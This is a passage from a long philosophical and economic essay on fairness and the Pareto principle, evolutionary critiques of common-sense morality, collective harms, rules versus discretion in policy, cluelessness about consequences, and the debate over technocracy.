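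He then extends the idea to fairness in general. In outline, a society first identifies the fairest available option, by whatever theory of fairness it holds, and everyone is entitled to that option. The society chooses something else only if everyone prefers it. Suppose A is the fairest option in the numerical example. Both people prefer the improved B, so they waive their claim to A and get B. But if B gave one person 20 units and the other 9.99, the second person could insist on A. Under this scheme, fairness influences what the society chooses but never leaves everyone worse off.

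The scheme works by giving up two conditions that Kaplow and Shavell rely on, one of which is continuity. If the second person's share of B rises from 9.99 to 10.01, fairness goes from deciding the matter to having no influence. Kaplow and Shavell object that the scheme would then accept even the greatest unfairness if everyone gained a billionth of a cent, which hardly takes fairness seriously. Chang replies that the small change matters because it leaves nobody with a complaint. That reply is reasonable if unfairness is always unfairness to somebody, but it doesn't help Tom, who would object to cloning even if everyone affected were content.

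The other condition, independence, is harder to give up. It requires that a society's ranking of two options not depend on whether a third is available. Suppose option D gives the first person 9 units and the second 30, and is less fair than A but fairer than B. If only D and the improved B are available, D is the fairest, and the second person can insist on it. If A is available too, everyone is entitled to A instead. Both people prefer B to A, but the first person does not prefer D to A, so the society chooses B. Adding A reverses the choice between B and D, even though the society never chooses A.

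Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of reversal absurd, and they warn that people could spend money to make an option feasible just to change the decision. In a parliament, for example, a group might introduce a bill that nobody intends to pass. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replies that a right people can waive has to work this way. The prude agrees to read the book only because the other person would otherwise read it. If the other person can no longer read it, the prude has no reason to give up the right not to.

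This is more convincing for two people striking a bargain than for a legislature, where whoever controls the agenda could exploit it. Still, Chang has shown that the word "any" in the title of Kaplow and Shavell's article is too strong, since his method gives weight to fairness and never violates the Pareto principle. But no single continuous ranking can stay the same whatever is on the agenda, count fairness for its own sake and always respect the Pareto principle.

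In a comment on the same article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) pointed out another limit, that the theorem covers only one society with one set of preferences. Two countries could each rank policies by welfare alone but use different formulas, for reasons that have nothing to do with welfare. Both would respect the Pareto principle, yet the overall approach would not be welfarist as many theorists define the term. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed in their reply but called this irrelevant to their purpose. People who think that the punishment should fit the crime want that principle to count within their own country.

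Even within one country, though, some moral convictions can influence policy without breaking the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell, replying to Chang, say that their argument does not rule out favouring some people over others in the distribution of welfare, even giving more to Joe because he is tall. Suppose a society gives double weight to the first person's welfare because of a past injustice. A policy that gives each of two people 10 units scores 30, and a policy that gives the first person 8 and the second 13 scores 29. The society chooses the policy with less total welfare, but it will never choose one that is worse for both people than an available alternative, because making both better off always raises the score if the weights are the same for every option. Many opinions about who deserves help could take this form, but Tom's can't, because he objects to what clinics do rather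 than to who benefits.

### Does a conviction count as part of welfare?

Sen and Chang also disagree about what it means for everyone to be better off. Suppose the lewd person turns down the bargain because what the prude reads is nobody else's business. The lewd person might still have been happier with the bargain. Sen understands the Pareto principle in terms of people's happiness, or their own idea of their well-being, so he would say that turning down the bargain can violate it. Chang understands the principle in terms of what people choose when they take everything into account, so on his version turning down the bargain doesn't violate it.

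Suppose that licensing cloning would make everyone happier, including Tom, because better medical care would more than make up for his distress, but he still votes against it. On Sen's version of the principle, a ban would leave everyone worse off. On Chang's version it would not, because Tom prefers the ban and that version requires unanimity. No policy that Tom sincerely opposes could be better for everyone in Chang's sense. Chang thinks it is illiberal to override someone who chooses to go without a benefit. That is persuasive if the whole country agrees with Tom, but if he is alone, he is also asking other people to go without a benefit they want.

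Kaplow and Shavell count distress like Tom's against a policy. Even when such distress is counted, acting on everyone's convictions can make everyone worse off. Suppose half of a country wants to ban alcohol and the other half wants to ban Sunday shopping, and each half enjoys what the other wants to ban. Each person gains 1 unit of wellbeing when their own side's ban passes and loses 3 when the other side's does. If the government passes both bans, everyone ends up 2 units worse off. This supports Baron's case for replacing moralistic goals with altruistic ones, though he concedes that moralistic goals might do more good than harm.

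Counting every feeling can favour harming a minority. Chang borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a majority is so prejudiced that the presence of a small minority upsets it. If each bigot would gain 1 unit from expelling the minority and each victim would lose 1,000, simple addition would favour expulsion once there were more than 1,000 bigots for every victim. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that real hatred is never intense enough to produce such a result. Chang answers that the hatred does not have to be intense if there are enough bigots.

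Chang would therefore ignore preferences about other people's lives except when everyone gains from satisfying them. Kaplow and Shavell ask who would decide which preferences to ignore, since love for one's children is also a preference about someone else's life. Without Chang's exception, ignoring such preferences would bring back the conflict with the Pareto principle. If only each person's wishes about their own reading counted, the best result in Sen's example would be for the lewd person to read the book, even though both people would prefer a different result.

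Whether such feelings count matters more to the cloning bill than the theorem does. In an earlier article that Chang quotes, Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged that the Pareto principle "may not directly determine policy choices in most real situations". Suppose a ban would spare a million people like Tom 1 unit of distress each but leave 1,000 couples 500 units worse off each. Neither passing nor rejecting the ban would be better for everyone, so the principle doesn't settle the choice. The ban does more good than harm if the distress counts (1,000,000 units against 500,000), and only harm if it doesn't.

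## Why might values that work in small groups fail in large societies?

Ana votes based on results, so most of the criticism of Tom doesn't apply to her. But she probably doesn't care about all results equally. One sick child on her street may upset her more than a thousand sick children in a country she has never visited, or a thousand who will be born in 2150. If most people react this way, a society can choose badly even when nobody puts principle above results.

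The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that most people are like this. They blame common-sense morality, the everyday moral rules and feelings most people share, which they think suits a village but not a world with nuclear weapons. This is an evolutionary mismatch argument, which claims that a trait that was useful where it evolved does harm in new surroundings. *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) gives a short version of the argument, which can be summarized in seven claims.

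1. For most of the past 150,000 years, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that could change only a few acres. Common-sense morality took shape in those groups.
2. People feel concern mainly for family, friends and whoever is in front of them.
3. They care more about the near future than the distant future.
4. They judge it worse to do harm than to allow it.
5. They feel responsible for a result to the extent that they caused it, so they feel little responsibility for a small share of a joint harm.
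6. Modern technology lets people affect the whole world for centuries.
7. Harming is easier than benefiting, and technology has made people better at both.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that people who meet ordinary moral standards may still cause a catastrophe or fail to prevent one. They therefore want research into drugs and other biomedical ways to strengthen moral motivation, alongside moral education.

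Technology has produced vaccines as well as weapons, but Persson and Savulescu argue that harming people is easier than helping them. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), they point out that almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, while few drivers will ever have the chance to save that many. A living body depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them can kill it. A rescuer keeps only one of those conditions in place, and the person still needs all the others. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they add that people have built weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good.

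Smallpox vaccination, which has probably saved hundreds of millions of lives, is a difficult case for Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good. But eradicating smallpox took the cooperation of governments around the world, while a small group might be able to bring back a deadlier version. Persson and Savulescu mention Australian scientists who accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse, and whose study then appeared on the internet.

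If one person in 10 million would release such a virus given the means, that would be about 800 people in a population of 8 billion. Common-sense morality is hardly to blame for what these people would do, since they would be violating it. It is more plausibly to blame when ordinary people cause harm without meaning to. The philosopher William MacAskill is hopeful about the distant future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but reply that people can do enormous harm by accident or as a side effect of helping those close to them.

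### A million small harms

Suppose a town of a million people lies upstream of a village of 1,000. Each townsperson pours a tin of solvent down the drain, because a trip to a depot would take an hour. Each tin shortens every villager's healthy life by one minute, too little for anyone to notice.

| | Time the town saves | Healthy life the village loses |
|---|---|---|
| **One tin** | 1 hour | 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) |
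| **A million tins** | About 114 years | About 1,900 years |

Each villager loses nearly two years of healthy life, although no single tin did anyone a noticeable harm.

Persson and Savulescu compare such cases to people ruining a lawn by each walking across it occasionally. None of them feels that they destroyed the lawn, because each did only a little of the damage. Persson and Savulescu blame the idea that responsibility shrinks with a person's causal share, but in the solvent example the mistake is rounding that share down to nothing because no victim would notice it. A millionth of the village's loss is still 17 hours, and a townsperson who felt responsible for exactly that much would have a good reason to spend an hour going to the depot. Many townspeople would probably be ashamed to make one villager lose 17 hours, but 1,000 people losing a minute each is much harder to picture.

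*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Persson and Savulescu, 2012) describes herdsmen who share a pasture that will fail unless almost all of them graze fewer cattle. A herdsman has a selfish reason to cut back only if enough of the others will do the same and his own reduction might make the difference. In a village, he knows the others and can see who is cheating. In a very large group he can't do either, and the effect of his own cattle becomes negligible. Persson and Savulescu think he then has no altruistic reason to cut back either. All that remains is a sense that it would be unfair to benefit from other people's sacrifices, and this tends to be weak among strangers.

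They go too far in saying that no altruistic reason remains. The village loses 1,000 minutes to each tin of solvent, whether or not anyone notices. The expected harm can be the same even if single tins do nothing. Suppose that each villager loses 1,000 minutes only when every thousandth tin is poured. Someone who doesn't know how many tins the others have poured has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering that loss, so the expected harm is the same as before. Their claim holds only if one person's contribution can't make a difference, for example because the river is already too polluted for another tin to make it worse.

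Even in that case, Persson and Savulescu argue, a person can share the responsibility. They imagine a machine that will kill a man called Vic if at least 51 of 100 voters want him dead. It mixes the votes and counts until it finds 51 on one side. If 75 people vote for death, 24 of their votes play no part in killing him, but all 75 voters seem equally to blame. This is convincing about the voters, who wanted Vic to die, but the townspeople only wanted to save an hour. In Persson and Savulescu's view, blame depends on what people intend and on what they believe or could be expected to believe, so a townsperson who knows about the village would still be at fault. That seems right, but such a person might feel guilty and still see no point in being the only one to go to the depot.

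### How good is the evidence?

The claim about doing and allowing harm has the most experimental support, from research on omission bias. Persson and Savulescu base the claim about limited concern partly on evolution. A child shares half of each parent's genes, so genes that make parents care for their children tend to spread. They also observe that sympathy hardly grows with the number of people suffering. Someone may feel much the same about 100 victims as about one, but helping 100 may take 100 times the effort, so each victim is likely to get less help.

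Their evidence for a bias towards the near future is that people can feel great relief when a painful operation is put off for a day, even though the delay makes it hardly less likely to happen. Most readers will probably recognise the feeling. But the example concerns the timing of someone's own pain, so it doesn't by itself show that the same bias explains the neglect of people who will live a century from now. Those people are also strangers, and limited concern for strangers might be enough to explain the neglect.

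*Enlightened Tribalism* (Faria, Anomaly and Willy, 2024) defends favouring one's own group as a virtue and cites further evidence that people do it. In one study, infants relied more on an adult's gaze when the adult was of their own race. In another, American liberals showed as much bias towards their own side as conservatives did. The infants may simply have been responding to faces like those they saw at home. The political bias seems real, but it also shows that people can become loyal to groups that did not exist in prehistory, so the boundary between insiders and outsiders can move.

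The account of how common-sense morality began is harder to check. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm to argue that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately shaped moral rules for the common good. Cofnas also warns against inferring a moral rule directly from an instinct. A popular theory traces the incest taboo to an evolved aversion to sex with people one grew up with, but that aversion is different from a belief that nobody should have sex with a sibling. Similarly, an instinct to love one's own children is not the same as a rule that everyone should put their own children first.

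If Cofnas is right, people have been redesigning their morality for a very long time, so doing it again may be less unnatural than it sounds. But the diagnosis could still be right, because rules that a band of 150 people made for its own good could neglect everyone else, and they would have been much easier to enforce when everybody knew who had broken them.

The evolutionary history also matters less to the argument than it seems. If people neglect distant strangers, that is a problem whatever caused it. An evolutionary origin doesn't show that the neglect will be hard to change, as the argument assumes, because some evolved traits respond quickly to a new environment. People have used similar evolutionary accounts to support very different politics. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought an ancient instinct to demand fair shares threatened modern society, whereas Persson and Savulescu want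 to strengthen people's sense of justice.

### When moral feelings make a conflict worse

In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene distinguished conflicts within a group from conflicts between groups with different moralities. Within a group, the usual problem is selfishness, as when a herdsman is tempted to graze extra cattle. Guilt, gratitude and anger at cheats help restrain him, and Greene thinks people can generally rely on such feelings in these conflicts.

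The same feelings can worsen conflict between groups. Suppose one village gives every family an equal share of its pasture, and the next village lets each family keep whatever land it has fenced. If a drought drives both into the same valley, each may see the other's herdsmen as thieves. Greene calls this the "tragedy of commonsense morality". He advises relying less on moral feeling in such conflicts and reasoning more slowly about which arrangement would have the best consequences for everyone.

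The country in the previous section had this kind of conflict. It banned alcohol to please one half of its people and Sunday shopping to please the other. Making these people more conscientious could have left them even worse off, because each half might have enforced its own ban more strictly. Any plan to strengthen moral motivation faces this difficulty. Persson and Savulescu accept that people must also reason about what justice requires and who deserves concern, but groups with different moralities may reach different answers. Greene's advice has a similar limit, because Tom would see a decision based on consequences as a victory for Ana.

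### Can concern for outsiders keep growing?

Many people now care about outsiders more than the theory of small competing groups would predict. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell describe four examples in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. Many people think that cruelty to animals wrongs the animals themselves, and they support laws against it. They think moral rules should apply equally to people of every race and sex. They believe all human beings have rights that their governments must respect. And they want to protect people who can neither repay help nor retaliate, such as some severely disabled people. Societies spend a lot of money on these commitments, so people must do more than profess them.

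Buchanan and Powell also cite a survey which found that nearly half of people worldwide had helped a stranger. This is weaker evidence because the figure may include small favours to people nearby.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that wider concern may now be in everyone's interest, since technology has given poor and oppressed people more ways to retaliate violently. Buchanan and Powell answer that this can't explain concern for animals, and that the costs of global inequality fall mostly on the poor themselves. They add that if concern did grow because circumstances made it useful, that would show that concern can change with circumstances.

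In their own explanation, Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders to the armour of some water fleas. These fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where there are predators. Buchanan and Powell think people similarly develop hostility to outsiders when they see signs of danger from other groups, such as raids, disease or competition for food. Without such signs, people are more open to trading with outsiders or marrying them. Buchanan and Powell say "dial" may be a better word than "switch", because a society can be more inclusive in some ways than in others.

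As evidence, they point to signs of very early long-distance trade and to the alliances and marriages that hunter-gatherers form with other groups. People who rejected every outsider could hardly have formed such ties. They also compare chimpanzees, whose food is scattered and who often raid their neighbours, with bonobos, which have plenty of food and are fairly peaceful. But they argue that bonobos evolved to be peaceful after the two species separated. The comparison therefore shows that scarcity can affect how hostility evolves, but it doesn't show that an individual's attitudes will soften when conditions improve.

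Even if the theory is right, inclusive morality can shrink when hardship returns or when leaders persuade people that outsiders are a threat. Buchanan and Powell call it a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only in highly favourable conditions. They also think that favouring one's own group varies less with circumstances than hostility to others does. The outsiders may be fellow citizens, and Buchanan's later book *Our Moral Fate* describes ideology as an adaptation for competition between groups in modern conditions.

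Persson and Savulescu, in *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, reply that Buchanan and Powell underestimate how far group-based morality is hard-wired. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, raises an objection that seems more serious. If concern for outsiders depends on good conditions, it will be missing in the harsh conditions where it matters most. A long drought, for example, could increase both the number of refugees and the fear of them. Sauer prefers institutions that work regardless of how people feel about outsiders.

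Faria and colleagues object that even in good times, inclusive groups will eventually lose out to groups that favour their own members, because those groups tend to have more children. They support this with simulations and with high birth rates in countries that they regard as more tribal. But children don't always keep their parents' values, which weakens the argument. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that cultures change faster than genes and that inclusive ideas could spread to other groups, though they doubt this will happen. In any case, the process they describe would take many generations, so it has little bearing on whether people can cooperate on climate change this century.

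Buchanan and Powell's reply also addresses only part of the diagnosis. They give good reasons to think that concern can extend to strangers, but not that people will give more thought to the distant future or to their own small share of a joint harm. Someone could care about everyone in the village and still pour the solvent away because they think one tin makes no difference.

### Wrong values, weak motives or poor coordination?

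That person is mistaken about right and wrong, but townspeople might pour solvent down the drain for other reasons, and each reason needs a different response.

| What the townsperson thinks | What has failed | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| "One tin can't be wrong, because nobody will notice it." | The content of the person's values | An argument, such as the sum in the table above |
| "It's wrong, but I can't be bothered to go." | Motivation | More concern for the villagers, or a fine |
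| "I'd go if most people did, but they won't." | Coordination | A rule that people expect others to follow |

Persson and Savulescu distinguish knowing what is right from being motivated to do it, but they use the commons example less carefully. Herdsmen with ordinary values could save their pasture by agreeing on a grazing limit and punishing anyone who exceeds it. Institutions have already used such rules to extend cooperation far beyond 150 people. Taxpayers fund hospitals for strangers without having to trust or like them, partly because the law makes everyone else pay too.

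Whether such a rule is easy to adopt depends on who suffers the harm. Suppose the town had no neighbours, and each tin instead took a minute from each of 1,000 other townspeople, with the harm spread evenly. Everyone would save an hour by using a tin and lose about 17 to other people's tins, so even completely selfish people would vote for a ban. But when the victims live downstream, each townsperson would lose an hour under a ban and gain nothing, so to support it they have to care about the villagers, or at least think that harming them is wrong.

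Climate change is mostly like the downstream case. Savulescu and Persson expect the worst damage to come late this century or afterwards and to fall mainly on poor countries, so they doubt that voters in rich democracies will accept tough laws. They may be too pessimistic, because voting for a law demands less than acting alone. A voter who supports a carbon tax pays it only if it passes, and then everyone else pays too.

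Shared biases can also lead large electorates to the wrong decision. According to the jury theorem, a mathematical result, if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and voters judge independently, the majority of a large electorate will almost certainly be right. With 10,001 voters who each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

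Savulescu and Persson think that concern for one's own group and for the near future makes voters less than 50% likely to choose correctly on climate policy. That is plausible, but they give no data on how often voters do. The animal welfare laws that Buchanan and Powell describe show that the public will sometimes give something up to protect animals that can't vote or do anything in return. But those laws protect animals that are alive now, and a country can pass them without waiting for other countries to do the same.

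## Can ignoring outcomes case by case lead to better outcomes?

A government that always does what would be best at the moment can end up worse off, by its own standard, than one that follows a rule without asking whether the rule is worth following today. This can happen even if officials are unselfish, unbiased and well informed.

### When people can predict what a government will do

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain that a country would be better off leaving empty. Suppose, with invented figures, that living there is worth $50 million to the people who would move in, floods would cost them $100 million, and levees would cost the government $80 million. If people expect no levees, they stay away. But once the houses are there, levees would prevent more damage than they cost, so a government that cares about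 outcomes will build them. People expect this and move in, and the country spends $80 million on something worth $50 million. If everyone knew the government would refuse to build levees, nobody would move in, so the country would avoid the loss and the government would never have to refuse anyone.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott also use the example of patents. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it does the most good, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent anything. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a background paper for their Nobel prize, adds a case about savings. After people have saved, a tax on their capital can't discourage that saving, so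 the government's best choice is to tax capital as heavily as it can before it taxes wages, but people who expect this save nothing.

Their best-known example concerns inflation. In a simple version of it, a government wants to minimise the loss

π² + (π − e − 2)²

where π is the inflation rate in per cent and e is the rate people expected when they agreed their wages. The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the harm from unemployment, which the government would like to be two points below its normal level. Inflation that is higher than expected makes labour cheaper, so employers hire more people, and each unexpected point lowers unemployment by one point.

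1. The government promises zero inflation and people believe it, so e = 0. If it keeps the promise, the loss is 0² + (0 − 0 − 2)² = 4.
2. Once people have agreed their wages, the government can do better by breaking the promise. The loss is now π² + (π − 2)², which is lowest where its slope, 2π + 2(π − 2), equals zero. That happens at π = 1, where the loss is 1 + 1 = 2.
3. People can work this out too, so they won't expect zero. For any e, the slope is 2π + 2(π − e − 2), and the government does best by choosing π = 1 + e/2. If people expect 1, it chooses 1.5. If they expect 1.5, it chooses 1.75.
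4. Expectations stop rising only when people expect exactly what the government will do. This requires e = 1 + e/2, so e = 2 and π = 2. The loss is 2² + (2 − 2 − 2)² = 8.
5. If the government can't depart from zero inflation, people expect zero and the loss is 4.

Unemployment is at its normal level in both steps 4 and 5, because nobody is surprised. The government that chooses afresh each time therefore has 2% inflation without lower unemployment. Suddenly cutting inflation to zero wouldn't help it either. If people expect 2% and it delivers zero, unemployment rises to two points above normal, so the loss is 0² + (0 − 2 − 2)² = 16.

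Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in such cases isn't stupid, evil or short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result is surprising because it arises even if the ruler isn't greedy and all households are identical.

Now suppose the finance minister is someone like Tom, who thinks that breaking a promise about inflation is wrong whatever it would do for employment. If people know this about him, they expect zero inflation and the loss is 4. If Ana has the job and people know that she judges each decision by its results, the loss is 8, so Tom is the better minister by her own standard.

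The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a less extreme solution, an independent central bank run by someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If this person gives inflation four times the weight that citizens give it, inflation settles at 0.5%. The loss by the citizens' standard is then 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, which is nearly the best available result, even though the person they appointed doesn't share their values.

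Since the early 1990s, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and other countries have tried this by giving their central banks more independence, usually with stable prices as the main goal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits these reforms with helping to keep inflation low, and cites studies in which independent central banks reduced inflation without raising average unemployment. Other changes in the same period may have helped too, but most arguments for ignoring outcomes have much weaker evidence behind them.

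### How rigid should the rule be?

A government that thinks ahead may be able to keep its promise without a rule. Suppose breaking the promise makes people expect 2% inflation the next year, after which they trust the government again. Breaking it then reduces this year's loss from 4 to 2 but raises next year's from 4 to 8. The government should keep the promise if it gives next year's loss more than half the weight of this year's. So Ana could do as well as Tom if she cares about her reputation and will be in office long enough to need it.

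A rigid rule can also do worse than no rule. Suppose that after people agree on their wages, an event such as an oil crisis raises or lowers unemployment by s points, with equal probability. The second term of the loss becomes (π − e − 2 − s)². The table gives the average loss under three policies.

| Policy | Shocks of 2 points | Shocks of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation whatever happens | 8 | 13 |
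| The government chooses afresh | 10 | 12.5 |
| A rule that sets inflation at half the shock | 6 | 8.5 |

The rigid rule works better than deciding case by case when shocks are small, but slightly worse when they are larger, because the government can't respond to a crisis. The flexible rule is best whether shocks are small or large, but the public has to be able to check that the government is following it and not inventing shocks as an excuse. Kydland and Prescott therefore prefer simple rules, which make any departure obvious.

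They also suggest that changes to such rules could take effect only after two years. This is clever because it lets a government correct a bad rule but gives people time to adjust their wages first, so the change doesn't surprise them. They would allow faster changes in an emergency, but someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

All of this supports following a rule even when breaking it would do good, as Tom does and Ana finds hard to justify. But the rule is justified only by its results, and if zero inflation stopped producing good ones, Kydland and Prescott would want a different rule. Time inconsistency is a reason to stick to whichever policy is better, and it doesn't favour any particular rule about cloning. A country that licensed clinics might need to bind itself not to close them as soon as they had spent money on equipment, and a country that banned them might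 need to bind itself not to give in once a few had opened illegally.

### When nobody knows how things will turn out

In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the government knows exactly what its actions will do. They contrast this with an older argument by the economist Milton Friedman, who wanted rules because governments know too little about how strongly and how soon their policies will work. Friedman's argument might defend Tom better, because it challenges Ana's claim to know which policy has better results.

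The philosopher James Lenman took this worry to its extreme in a 2000 article. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This was right judging by what anyone could have foreseen, but the woman turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost anything people do could have effects on this scale, because small changes in who meets whom, and when, change which children are born in every later generation. The foreseeable results of an action are a tiny part of its total results. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people hardly ever have any idea what is right.

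The philosopher Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, thinks that cases like the bandit's are less worrying than they look. Either sparing or killing the woman might lead to a tyrant centuries later, and the bandit has no reason to think one more likely to do so than the other. If he treats the two possibilities as equally likely, they cancel out, and he can decide based on what he does know. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness.

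Greaves is more troubled by complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no obvious way to weigh them. Charities that provide healthcare in poor countries save lives, but they might also weaken political pressure on governments to provide it. No equally plausible opposite effect balances this possibility, so someone has to estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and well-informed people could reasonably reach very different numbers. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she thinks.

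The cloning bill looks like a complex case. Licensing might lead to better treatments for inherited disease, or to parents expecting to choose more and more about their children, and Ana can't claim to know the total effect over 200 years. But nobody knows the effects of a ban over 200 years either. If ignorance is a reason not to trust the case for licensing, it is equally a reason not to trust the claim that a ban is safer. Greaves has also pointed out that cluelessness is just as serious for other plausible moral theories, because any plausible theory gives consequences some weight. Tom avoids the problem on this issue by giving them no weight, but that doesn't show he is right to ignore them.

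*Why EA needs to be more conservative*, an essay for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible), recommends dealing with cluelessness as cautious politicians do. Such politicians rely on prudence and good judgement, and care more about avoiding disasters than achieving great successes. This may be sensible, but it is nearly the opposite of Tom's approach, because using judgement means deciding case by case, and trying to avoid disasters still involves looking at outcomes.

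The essay also observes that the larger a decision is, the more people expect whoever makes it to answer for all its effects. This counts against applying Tom's approach to governments. People don't expect a doctor to ask whether a patient's organs would do more good in somebody else, because the doctor is responsible only for the patient. But a ruler who puts a hospital where it is easy to recruit staff can't dismiss the patients who die in traffic on the way there as somebody else's responsibility.

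### Rules that nobody fully understands

Even if nobody can calculate the effects of a policy, evidence from experience might show that some rules work. Hayek thought inherited rules contain a great deal of such evidence. In his account, people keep promises and respect property without knowing everything these habits do for their society. Groups with useful habits prosper, and others copy them. Over many generations this process can draw on more experience than any planner could collect, even if nobody can explain why the rules work. Hayek thought people could criticize tradition, but could sensibly revise only one part of it at a time, by checking how well that part fitted with the rest.

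This is a good reason to hesitate before abolishing a rule just because its purpose isn't obvious, but it doesn't show that every old rule is good. A practice can spread because it makes a group powerful, even while it does terrible harm to some of its members, and slavery lasted for thousands of years. Hayek's process also needs time and variety, and no society has had generations of experience with either licensing or banning cloning. Tom could say that he is applying an older rule, perhaps that people should not manufacture other people. But Baron thinks that stretching an old rule to cover a new case is what goes wrong with vaccines, and the experience behind the rule can't show whether extending it is a good idea.

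*Ethical Design Patterns*, a 2025 essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about rules that people design deliberately. It compares ethics to writing software. In a large program, each part can affect many others, and a programmer who tried to keep track of every interaction would soon be overwhelmed. Programmers therefore use design patterns, which are standard ways of arranging code that keep most parts from interfering with each other. Societies have the same difficulty, since a group of 150 people contains 11,175 pairs who might affect each other, and a city of a million contains about 500 billion. The essay lists attempts to do good, or to produce a particular result, that often backfire in such conditions, including political assassinations, price controls and well-funded campaigns to pressure the public.

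Some actions have predictable results even in a huge society. Someone who wants tea can buy some and drink it. The essay attributes this to property rights, which people worked out so that their plans would not keep interfering with each other. Similarly, someone founding a postal service could give it a simple purpose that everyone understands, promote people fairly for good work, and protect staff who report problems. An employee could then do the job well without calculating what is best for the nation's mail. On this view, moral rules not only summarise which actions turn out well but also make the world simple enough for people to predict what their actions will do.

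This idea, the most useful in the essay, explains why someone might refuse to consider exceptions even when they seem justified. Suppose an official faces 100 decisions about whether to lie to the public, and lying would be better in 5 of them. If the official judges each case correctly 90% of the time, they will on average tell 4.5 lies that do good and 9.5 that do harm, and miss 0.5 justified lies, for a total of 10 mistakes. An official who never lies makes only 5 mistakes, because exceptions are rare. But if a mistake in one of the 5 exceptional cases does ten times as much harm as a mistake in an ordinary one, judging case by case is better, with a total harm of 14.5 against 50. The better approach therefore depends on how common and how serious the exceptions are, which can only be settled by evidence about results.

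The essay accepts this and describes moral rules as patterns that people should choose and adapt to their circumstances, not as a list they should always obey. People learn how much to trust a rule by noticing what happens when they follow it. When two good rules conflict, a further rule can settle which one gives way, as when Jewish law permits breaking the Sabbath to save a life. The essay is mainly concerned with artificial intelligence. Its example there is the conflict between stopping companies from building something that experts think could well kill everyone and preventing governments from gaining so much control over technology that they become tyrannical. It expresses hope that people can find a rule to reconcile the two, but does not claim to have found one.

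It is less certain how much well-designed rules have achieved. The essay credits the group Mothers Against Drunk Driving with making it feel obviously wrong to drive after drinking, partly through phrases such as "designated driver" that gave people an alternative. One reader objected that public opinion turned against drunk driving only after accident statistics had made the danger undeniable, and pointed out that people kept using leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying chemicals until the damage was obvious. The reader seems right to doubt whether rules can change behaviour before the evidence is clear, but once it is, a simple rule may still change behaviour more than the statistics do.

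Another of the essay's examples shows how moral feelings can keep people from seeing results. In Vienna in the 1840s, about 7% of the women at Ignaz Semmelweis's hospital were dying after childbirth. Semmelweis, a doctor, collected strong evidence that far fewer would die if doctors washed their hands in a chlorinated solution, but the hospital dismissed him. Doctors did not yet know about germs, but the essay suggests that they also had no acceptable way to take in the idea that respected colleagues had been killing patients. They needed to pay more direct attention to outcomes, and it would have taken little effort to count deaths for a month with and without handwashing.

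### A test case: the argument about technocracy

If direct calculation usually fails in large societies, then government by experts should have a bad record. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, the economist Weyl (2019) argues that it does. He defines technocracy as leaving most policy to people trained in formal methods of improving social outcomes, with the public judging only the final results. Any formal model leaves things out, and Weyl thinks experts tend to overlook whatever doesn't affect people like themselves. If the public can object only after seeing the results, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the model.

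His examples include the planned capital of Brazil, which he describes as congested and deserted, and the rapid privatisation of Eastern European economies on the advice of a few Harvard economists. He also mentions the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Governments in the mid-twentieth century relied on it to manage the economy, but businesses learned to anticipate the policy. In the 1970s, several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

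The writer Scott Alexander answered in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that critics of experts keep choosing failures as their examples. Experts also planned compulsory vaccination, which tens of thousands of people in nineteenth-century England demonstrated against. Nine unelected judges desegregated American schools over violent local opposition. He thinks "technocracy" mixes up several separate questions, such as whether experts or the public decide, and whether they decide by a fixed procedure or by judgement.

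Alexander defends a position close to Kydland and Prescott's. A fixed procedure deliberately ignores relevant information, because people who are allowed to use their judgement will often use it badly. A simple formula for drawing electoral districts might produce clumsy boundaries, but it can't favour one party nearly as effectively as politicians drawing the lines themselves. He also cites research in which a statistical rule diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. Doctors who could combine the rule with their own judgement usually did worse than the rule alone. They were in the same position as the official with 100 chances to lie, and many of the exceptions they made must have been mistakes.

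In his reply, *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl says that he designs such procedures for a living and does not object to the procedures themselves. He objects to experts who adopt them without explaining them to people who think differently. He adds that desegregation did not really originate with experts, since activists had campaigned for it for decades.

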